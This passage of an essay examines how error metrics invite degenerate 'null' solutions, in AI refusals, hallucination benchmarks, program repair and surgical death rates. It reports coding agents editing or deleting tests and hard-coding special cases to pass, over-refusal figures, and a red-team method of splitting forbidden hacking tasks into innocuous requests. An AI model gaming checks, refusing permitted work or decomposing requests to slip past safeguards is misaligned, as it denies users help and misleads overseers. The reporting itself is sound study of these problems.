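| Full answer that slightly breaks the policy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here zero is the worst possible score instead of the best, and a bare refusal scores close to zero. To score higher, the model has to give the user something of value.

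The last row shows a weakness. If the best safe answer to a question scores only 0.4, the full answer that slightly breaks the policy wins with 0.5. Yuan and colleagues aim for the model to be as helpful as possible within the constraints of the policy, but only the most serious violations always score zero. Because a product lets enough helpfulness outweigh a mild violation, the policy isn't a constraint in Nozick's sense.

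To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one on refusals and one with the new reward. Yuan and colleagues gave them about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and had another model grade the replies. The model trained with the new reward was safer than the other on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. Its helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, was more than a point higher on malicious prompts and slightly higher on harmless and dual-use ones.

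The large gain on malicious prompts is little evidence of reduced over-refusal, since the model was right to refuse those requests. The grading scale gave a bare refusal 1 and a reply with concrete alternatives 3, so a model could gain two points by refusing more constructively. The smaller gain on harmless prompts is a better measure of how far the new reward reduced over-refusal. The averages also excluded unsafe replies, so they compare somewhat different sets of answers.

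Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automatic grades. On 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity, they rated 90 per cent of the new model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained on refusals. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

OpenAI then used the method in GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model with different training data, so the new reward may account for only part of the difference.

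Yuan and colleagues report in a footnote that the controlled model was slightly less safe than the one trained on refusals when given malicious prompts about illegal activity. They think the extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that lets helpfulness outweigh a slight violation.

### What caution costs

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risk of excessive caution is as real to the company as the risk of harm. It adds that failing to help usually has downsides, even if they are sometimes worth accepting. The constitution still requires Claude to refuse requests that violate its absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping with biological weapons.

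Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on tests carried out before release, gives figures for both kinds of failure. Each model was tested once on its own and once with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's Claude.ai app, which include advice on safety:

| Model | Harmless requests refused: alone | In the app | Harmful requests handled safely: alone | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
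| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also made every model refuse more harmless requests, so the trade-off still exists, though it has become small. Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests fell from 5.3 to 0.5 per cent, while it refused about one more harmless request in 300. The trade-off is harder to see when comparing models, as it was in the audit. Sonnet 5 refused the most harmless requests in the app but was not the safest model there.

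Some of the replies counted as failures on harmful requests may have been appropriate. Fable 5.1, for instance, refused to name a dose for injecting a drug but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many replies like this, including some that discouraged drug use. Training a model to satisfy such a grader would reward it for withholding safety information from drug users.

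Over-refusal remains more common in some specialised work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Accepting over-refusal where misuse could be catastrophic

The figures in the system card leave out a second layer of protection. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check conversations with Fable for dangerous biology and cybersecurity. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, requests that the classifiers blocked went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company was "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to divert some legitimate scientific and security work.

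*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back on a weaker model in about 8 per cent of the tasks in one broad test, mostly on science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The argument for accepting this depends on how much harm an attack could do. Suppose that each blocked question wastes an hour of a legitimate user's time, and that one blocked question in 100,000 would have enabled an attack. Blocking is then worthwhile if an attack does more damage than the loss of 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's work. An engineered pandemic would be far worse than that. Because a burglary does much less damage, the same reasoning doesn't justify refusing to discuss locks unless burglars ask a much larger share of the questions. The case for blocking is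 stronger if a weaker model answers the blocked questions, because users then lose only the difference between the two answers.

The calculation can also justify too many refusals. If the possible disaster is large enough, even a minute chance of it is a reason to refuse, as it would be under an infinite penalty, and almost any question about biology carries such a chance. The calculation should count only what the answer adds to what an attacker could already find or work out, and most answers about biology add nothing.

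*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers a different defence. It puts wrongly diverted requests at about 5 per cent and argues that critics compare this with the wrong alternative, because without strict classifiers Anthropic would not have released Fable and users would have had the weaker model 100 per cent of the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic similarly credits strong safeguards with allowing it to release a later version to all users.

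This is convincing for a typical user, who gets the better model 19 times out of 20. But the Vals AI result suggests that biologists got the worse model about that often, at least on questions in their own field. An average over-refusal rate doesn't show this difference, much as an average safety score doesn't show how a model treats people with disabilities.

Releasing Fable 5 did not require the original strictness either. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent. The company still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic therefore came to judge most of the original blocks unnecessary, although it may have needed those two months to find out which ones.

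With Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a similar distinction in cybersecurity. The model may look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Anthropic still kept what it calls a wider safety margin, so its classifiers still block some harmless requests.

Outside testers showed why a margin might help. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, divided forbidden hacking tasks into small requests that were each defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 answered them because it was never shown the overall purpose. In four sessions, the testers produced a working attack after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. A classifier that judges each request on its own merits could not have stopped this, and one that blocked all the pieces would also have blocked the programmers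 who ask for them every day. Anthropic believes weaker models could probably have produced comparable results unaided, in which case blocking the pieces would have done very little to hinder the attackers while denying those programmers a good deal of help.

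## Minimising errors

Few chatbots would make fewer factual errors than one that always replies "I don't know", just as few would do less harm than one that refuses every request. A developer who wants answers has to decide how sure the model should be before it answers, which depends on how helpful a right answer would be and how harmful a wrong one would be.

### When a model should answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

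p − c(1 − p)

if it answers. This is above zero, and so better than silence, when

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If the penalty c is 3, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. At 80 per cent it can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and at 70 per cent, 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Heavier penalties raise the threshold, to 90 per cent when c is 9 and 99 per cent when c is 99, but it never reaches 100 per cent, so a model that is sure enough always does better to answer.

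If correct answers score zero and wrong answers lose c points, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of −c(1 − p) for answering. This is never above zero, so the model never does worse by staying silent, just as a chatbot penalised only for harm never did worse by refusing. If c is 3, a model that is 99 per cent sure of its answer still loses 0.03 points on average by giving it.

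If a test rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones, c is 0 and so is the threshold, which means the model should answer every question, even when it can only guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models work this way and so encourage hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Guessing would have been a good strategy on a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

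Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Developers who want their models to do well on these tests therefore have a reason to train them to guess.

The argument establishes the incentive but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues trace some of the guessing to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They prove that a model must make errors if it imitates its training text well. The proof needs this condition to exclude the null solution, a model that always says "I don't know",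 which makes no errors but imitates the text poorly.

Their remedy is to state the penalty in each question, with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some level t, because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. This is the threshold formula solved for c. (For a threshold of 75 per cent, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent confident should answer when c is 3 and stay silent when c is 9, so without a stated penalty, even a model that judges its own confidence perfectly cannot determine whether to answer.

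### Hallucination rates

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which are hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The model has no search tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. One of the published results is a "hallucination rate":

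wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + unanswered).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 50 per cent therefore gives 20 wrong answers. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, its figures were 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

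A model that never answers has no wrong answers, so its rate is 0 per cent, which is better than Argon's. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, came close with 1 per cent, the lowest rate on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard that included models from September 2026. The next lowest was 12 per cent. A model of that size can't answer many expert questions correctly, so it presumably left most of the test unanswered.

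The hallucination rate also penalises a model that guesses well. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers them all, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 100 per cent, because it gave a wrong answer to every question it missed instead of declining to answer. Declining all 100 questions would reduce the rate to 0 per cent, but the user would lose 60 correct answers.

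The firm's main score, the Omniscience Index, combines right and wrong answers:

100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions.

This is the scoring rule above with c set to 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. The model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 20, and the silent model scores 0. The first model therefore ranks above the silent one on the index, but below it when models are ranked by hallucination rate.

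The two measures can be far apart, as the results published in November 2025 show. Some of the figures below are calculated from those results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

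Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than Opus but also a much lower index, because it had much less knowledge. Opus had the highest index of all 36 models tested. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Even the model that answered least often attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. The scoring rule hasn't changed, so a silent model would still score 0, but it would now be far behind the leaders because the best models know enough to gain from answering.

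A falling hallucination rate can mean that a model has become better at recognising what it doesn't know, or only that it answers fewer questions. Accuracy helps to distinguish the two. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, without the loss of accuracy seen in some other models. Astra had therefore reduced its wrong guesses without withholding right answers. In September, by contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

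"Hallucination rate" means something different in other tests. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company changed to 2 per cent later the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Neither figure is comparable with the 51 per cent that Artificial Analysis measured on its own hard questions.

### Programs with nothing left to fail

Programs can also lower an error count by removal or concealment. GenProg repairs software by imitating natural selection. It makes many altered copies of a faulty program, keeps those that pass the most tests, and alters them again.

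*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the program's output were in order. GenProg altered the program so that it always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

GenProg had a positive goal, to pass as many tests as possible. But the tests checked only for the absence of a fault, so the null solution could still pass. An additional test that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled it out.

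In other experiments, researchers stored the correct output in text files and scored programs on how closely their output matched it. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had concealed the errors by deleting the files. The test then had nothing to compare the output with, so every program received a perfect score.

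A third project limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none, much as the Tetris program left its game paused. In all three cases, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

Researchers chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so the anecdotes don't show how often such things happen. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) describes two conflicting evaluations of GenProg that are a better guide. In 2012, researchers counted any repair that passed the tests and reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015, researchers counted only repairs that were correct and acceptable to a developer, and found 2. Judging what a developer would accept is partly subjective, but that can hardly account for so large a gap.

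### Coding agents and failing tests

Language models now write a lot of software, and their developers train and grade them largely by whether the code passes tests. An agent that can edit the tests can easily reduce the number of failures without fixing the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a programmer who complained that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug.

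Zhong and colleagues measured this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while one test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent when one test had been altered and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles with one altered test. The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats on the contradictory tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about half of those tasks, so it must have edited the tests in roughly two out of five attempts.

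GPT-5 used a wider range of tricks, including special cases, which are lines of code that return the result a test requires for one particular input. When the test has been altered, a special case makes the software worse. For example, adding a line that rejects 7 lets a function pass one more test but also introduces an error.

Cheating rates on impossible tasks show what agents do in the unusual case where honest work cannot succeed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 fair problems and left the test files open to editing. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never edited or deleted them. Google's Gemini CLI edited them in 0.7 per cent of runs and deleted them in 3.4 per cent, but its solutions were correct whenever it deleted a file. Gabor and colleagues think it had probably learned to clean up files after finishing a task. A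 monitor that counted deleted tests as cheating would have wrongly flagged those runs.

The problem is more common in training, when an agent makes many attempts at tasks it cannot yet do. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed training runs of one of the team's own models and found tampering with tests or expected results in 3.7 per cent, and with the software that runs the tests in 8.3 per cent. These runs passed 47 and 41 per cent of the time respectively, compared with 60 per cent overall. Tampering may be ineffective, or agents may resort to it mainly on tasks they are already failing.

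Agents were still cheating on impossible tasks in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published that year, reports a cheating rate of 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible coding problems, and 37.5 per cent when the instructions told it not to cheat. For Claude Mythos Preview the rates were 37.5 and 20 per cent. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 per cent of a set of impossible puzzles, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent. The models always passed by adding special cases, never by leaving a test edited.

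Ghosh's result suggests that the newest Claude models have largely stopped editing tests, at least on short puzzles. But GPT-5 also cheated rarely on short puzzles in 2025 and far more often on larger projects, so the result does not prove a steady decline in cheating.

#### Letting the agent stop

Like a right-or-wrong exam, a coding task that accepts only passing code gives no credit for admitting failure. Zhong and colleagues tested giving agents the option to stop and flag a faulty task for human review. On the contradictory tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 per cent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The agents did only slightly worse on the original, solvable tasks, so they were not using the option to avoid work.

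Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write special cases for the tests or use other tricks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, since programmers use failing tests to find their mistakes.

The Qwen Team kept the tests and added two checks during training. One removed tasks whose tests did not match their instructions, and the other monitored how the agent reached its solution. On three sets of programming tasks, the share the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. Its total pass rate therefore fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, and someone who saw only the number of failed tasks would have concluded that the agent had got worse.

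### The dark-room problem

Some neuroscientists think that avoiding a certain kind of error explains much of what living things do. According to the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, a creature's brain predicts what its senses will tell it, and the creature acts to keep its surprise low. Surprise has a technical meaning here. If the creature's model of the world, m, gives an observation o the probability p(o | m), then the surprise of that observation is

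−ln p(o | m).

It is zero for an observation that the model considers certain and grows as the observation becomes less likely. (Free energy is a quantity that is never less than surprise and is easier for a brain to calculate.)

Minimising prediction error seems to have an obvious degenerate solution. A creature could stay in a dark, silent room, where its sensory input would never change and its predictions would be right, but it would eventually starve. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently revived this objection. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book *Active Inference*, quotes his view that the "dead-end status" of this choice shows that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

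Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied to the problem in a 2012 paper, arguing that surprise depends on what a creature expects. On their account, a creature like us expects to eat and move about, so it would find a dark room very surprising and would leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* makes the same reply by distinguishing how varied a creature's sensations are from how surprising they are given the creature's own model. A dark room does minimise variety, but only surprise matters to the theory.

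Suppose a creature's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to eating on a given day and 0.1 to going without. A day with food has a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and a day without has −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Ten days in an empty dark room produce a total surprise of 23, compared with about 1 for ten days of successful foraging.

The reply works only if the creature keeps expecting food. If each hungry day made it expect hunger more, the room would gradually stop being surprising, and the null solution would return. Some expectations must therefore persist despite experience. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows for this by treating some, such as an aversion to dehydration, as innate products of natural selection.

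An expectation that survives any amount of contrary evidence, and that makes the creature go and look for food, is hard to tell apart from a desire for food. This is the main objection to the reply. It saves the theory by building positive goals into the expectations. The mathematics bears this out. Take any reward r(o) that a designer might give an agent for an observation o, and define the model's probabilities as

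p(o | m) = exp(r(o)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of o is then ln Z − r(o). Since ln Z is the same for every observation, the least surprising observation is always the one with the highest reward. Expecting food with a probability of 0.9 has the same effect as a reward that is ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher on days with food than on days without.

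Supporters of the theory use similar language. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* attributes the escape from the dark room to "prior preferences" in the creature's model. It also describes a version without preferences, in which minimising free energy gives the creature only an accurate picture of its surroundings. That version suits laboratory tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, where the participant has no reason to prefer one direction. An animal that has to find food also needs preferences.

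The review replies to Godfrey-Smith that models differ between species and individuals, so anyone applying the principle has to work out what each creature is minimising. This is a fair defence, since the theory never claimed that all creatures want monotony. But it means that "minimise surprise" predicts nothing about dark rooms until someone specifies what the creature expects. A human expects light, food and company and will leave, but *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat might be content to stay.

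## Lowering surgical death rates

A surgeon could avoid all surgical deaths by never operating. Surgeons have good reasons to operate, so nobody expects them to do this, but publishing their death rates gives them a reason to turn away the patients most likely to die. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing these rates in the early 1990s for heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a blocked artery.

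### What the states published

*Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) traces New York's report cards to its health commissioner, David Axelrod, who was concerned about high death rates at some hospitals. Raw rates would have been unfair to hospitals with sicker patients, so officials set up a registry that recorded each patient's condition as well as the outcome. The state released hospitals' rates in December 1990 and added rates for named surgeons within about two years. According to Relias Media's *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG*, the report for 1994 covered 31 hospitals and every surgeon who had performed more than 200 bypasses in three years.

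Pennsylvania released death rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. The state council that compiled them sent its guide to libraries, legislators and the press, and gave a free copy to anyone who asked, according to Relias Media's *How many patients really use quality report cards?*

Both states adjusted the rates for patients' risk. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, explain that New York recorded about 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and used them in a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of dying in hospital. Adding up these chances gives a hospital's expected deaths. Its risk-adjusted rate is then

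(actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

If 4 per cent of a hospital's patients die when the model predicted 5 per cent, and the statewide death rate is 3 per cent, the hospital's adjusted rate is 2.4 per cent.

### What a surgeon gains by refusing patients

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty have a 1 per cent risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10 per cent risk, so the surgeon can expect 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 deaths. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the high-risk patients will die if nobody operates on them.

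| Choice | Deaths after surgery | Surgeon's unadjusted rate | Deaths among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 2.8 | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| Refuse the 20 | 0.8 | 1% | 6.8 |

If the surgeon refuses the 20 patients, the surgeon's death rate falls by almost two thirds, but the number of deaths more than doubles. This is removal, and it lowers the average in the same way as expelling the pupil who fought most.

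Refusal isn't always harmful. If only 5 per cent of the 20 would die without surgery, refusing them would prevent one death. But the surgeon's death rate falls to 1 per cent in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the refusals caused or prevented deaths.

Accurate risk adjustment removes the advantage of refusing high-risk patients. The surgeon who operates on everyone has 2.8 deaths against 2.8 expected, and the one who refuses the 20 has 0.8 against 0.8, so both have a ratio of actual to expected deaths of 1. But if the model puts the risk of the 20 at 7 per cent instead of 10, expected deaths for the full group fall to 2.2. Operating on everyone then gives a ratio of 1.27, and the surgeon again does better by refusing the 20.

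Surgeons may well know of risks that a model misses, since one patient with diabetes can be much sicker than another. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* reports that one heart unit did not operate on 12.8 per cent of the patients referred to it, and judged two thirds of these too risky. Many of those it turned down had low scores on a standard risk model, so the surgeons were evidently relying on their own assessments.

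Surgeons also have reason to be cautious because, even if a model is right on average, they can still have a run of bad luck. This may hurt a surgeon's reputation more than an equal run of good luck would help it.

### Evidence that surgeons chose healthier patients

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The records cover 1987 to 1994 and include about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million patients admitted with a new heart attack. The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change over the same years in all other states, and then with the change in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey alone.

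The heart attack patients are essential to the design. A heart attack is an emergency that normally puts the patient in hospital, so surgeons can't choose who belongs to this group, although they can choose whom to operate on. As a measure of how ill patients were, Dranove and colleagues used the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. It changed as follows between 1990 and 1994:

| States | Bypass patients | Heart attack patients |
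|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| All others | +0.1% | +9.4% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | −1.6% | +8.6% |

Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the patients who received bypass surgery were healthier than before. After allowing for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent relative to all other states.

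Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but the whole increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients gained little, as their rate of readmission for heart failure fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. Among the sicker patients, that rate rose by about 2 points, from about 9 per cent, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by a little under half a point. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Hospital spending on the average heart attack patient rose by about 4 per cent, though the increase was smaller and not significant in the comparison with the three nearby states.

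Fewer bypasses can't explain all the harm to sicker patients. In the main analysis, these patients' chance of a bypass hardly changed. Their chance of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery from inside with a thin tube, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, less than the rise in readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that treatment delays and changes they couldn't observe also contributed. The comparison with the three nearby states fits their account better, because in it sicker patients' chance of a bypass fell by about 1 point and their chance of angioplasty by about 2 points.

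### Evidence that the report cards helped

Edward Hannan, who helped design New York's registry, and his colleagues found that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998), Peterson, DeLong and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of surgery among the state's Medicare patients fell by 33 per cent between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationally.

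Patients didn't appear to lose access either. Peterson and colleagues found that the share of older New Yorkers who went to another state for a bypass fell from 12.5 to 11.3 per cent, and that heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. Shahian and colleagues also report that the number of high-risk bypass patients in New York rose from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992, a much faster increase than among low-risk patients.

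Cutler and colleagues followed individual New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state flagged a hospital for high mortality, it treated about 5 fewer bypass patients a month, a drop equal to a tenth of the average hospital's volume. The drop was among low-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients did not change significantly. The hospital's adjusted death rate then fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8 per cent before the flag. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because a hospital is most likely to be flagged after an unlucky period.

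It's also uncertain how much of the statewide improvement came from publishing the report cards. Cutler and colleagues note that deaths in Massachusetts, which had no report cards, fell by a statistically similar amount between 1990 and 1992.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different patients. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had a bypass, they too found that the death rate within a year of surgery fell, by about 1 percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons choosing healthier patients, since the rate omits anyone a surgeon refused. Peterson and colleagues found that bypasses increased among heart attack patients, and Dranove and colleagues later found the same. But this overall increase could have occurred even if sicker patients were missing out.

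Peterson and colleagues' data also end earlier, in 1992, when Pennsylvania had only just published its first guide. Dranove and colleagues had two more years of data.

Both sides measure illness imperfectly. Shahian and colleagues call the use of previous hospital costs idiosyncratic, and a patient who avoided hospital last year may still be very ill. The registry's clinical records are more detailed, but the hospitals that filled them in knew that making patients look sicker would improve their adjusted death rates. Between 1989 and 1991, the recorded share of New York bypass patients with kidney failure rose from 0.4 to 2.8 per cent, and the share with chronic lung disease from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent. The registry's defenders attribute most of this to new definitions and the correction of earlier under-recording. If hospitals exaggerated some of the increase, the registry's figures overstate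 both the fall in adjusted death rates and the rise in high-risk patients.

In one survey, 67 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year because of the report cards. In Pennsylvania, 63 per cent said they were less willing to operate on such patients. A refused patient may still have found another surgeon, perhaps a better one. Less experienced surgeons refused patients more often, and a later New York study found that higher-risk patients tended to have surgeons with better results. Dranove and colleagues found that bypass patients at teaching hospitals were as ill as before, while other hospitals treated healthier patients on average. Better matching could lower deaths even though many surgeons were protecting their own death rates.

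### Stronger evidence from angioplasty

Several states later published death rates for angioplasty, where the signs of avoidance are clearer. Shahian and colleagues describe a study by Waldo and colleagues that compared heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts with those in six states without public reporting, from 2005 to 2011. In the reporting states, the odds of having an angioplasty were 19 per cent lower. As in the surgeon's example, the patients counted in the published rate did better, with 29 per cent lower odds of death, but the odds of death among all heart attack patients were 21 per cent higher.

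Not every study found extra deaths. Using Medicare data for 2002 to 2010, Joynt and colleagues also found fewer angioplasties in reporting states, but similar death rates among heart attack patients overall.

Shahian and colleagues conclude that doctors withhold risky treatment because of public reporting, but that the evidence is much stronger for angioplasty than for heart surgery. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, finds modest improvements in outcomes and calls risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended consequence. The review relies on surveys of surgeons and on studies of procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, a category that includes angioplasty, so it doesn't overturn the distinction between angioplasty and heart surgery. It also includes no formal assessment of bias in the studies.

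### Improving the risk adjustment

Surgeons who accept high-risk patients now seem to have less to fear than many of them believe. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of almost 495,000 bypass operations between 2008 and 2010. The fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients had 20 per cent fewer deaths than the model predicted. Either the model overstated the risk or these hospitals were unusually good, but difficult patients did not spoil their results in either case.

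This test can include only patients who had surgery. If surgeons had already turned away the patients whose risk the model understated, the model would look more accurate than it was.

Adding missing risks to a model can change what doctors do. After Massachusetts began reporting on angioplasty in 2003, the share of procedures performed on patients in shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, fell from 2.28 to 1.29 per cent in two years. The state then added a "compassionate use" category for patients in a coma or receiving resuscitation, among others. About 70 per cent of patients in this category died. By 2007 the share of patients in shock had risen to 1.7 per cent.

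Hospitals could also put patients in the new category who didn't belong there. When experts checked the 128 patients that hospitals had put in it in 2009, they accepted 91. Hospitals can also leave deaths out of a registry, which Hannan and colleagues found had happened in New York. Auditors therefore have to compare the registry with operating-room logs and official death records.

### Changing who is counted

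In 2006, New York began excluding angioplasty patients in the most severe shock from its published death rates. The share of heart attack patients in shock who had an angioplasty rose from 30.5 to 39.7 per cent, and their death rate in hospital fell from 47.1 to 35.5 per cent. Both changes were larger than in a pooled group of comparison states. But another study found that angioplasty rose more in Michigan, which did not publish rates, so part of New York's increase may reflect a wider trend.

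Excluding desperate cases from published death rates lets doctors treat those patients without risking their rates, but it also removes the public check on how well doctors treat them and creates a new way to hide deaths. In 2009, when Massachusetts allowed hospitals to exclude patients of exceptional risk, experts accepted only 7 of the 26 patients the hospitals proposed.

Counting the patients a surgeon refuses addresses the incentive more directly. If the surgeon's score covered all 100 patients who needed treatment, refusing the 20 would raise deaths from 2.8 to 6.8 and worsen the score. The score would improve if the surgeon refused patients whom surgery would only harm. Dranove and colleagues therefore suggest reporting deaths among everyone with an illness, such as a heart attack, not just those who have an operation.

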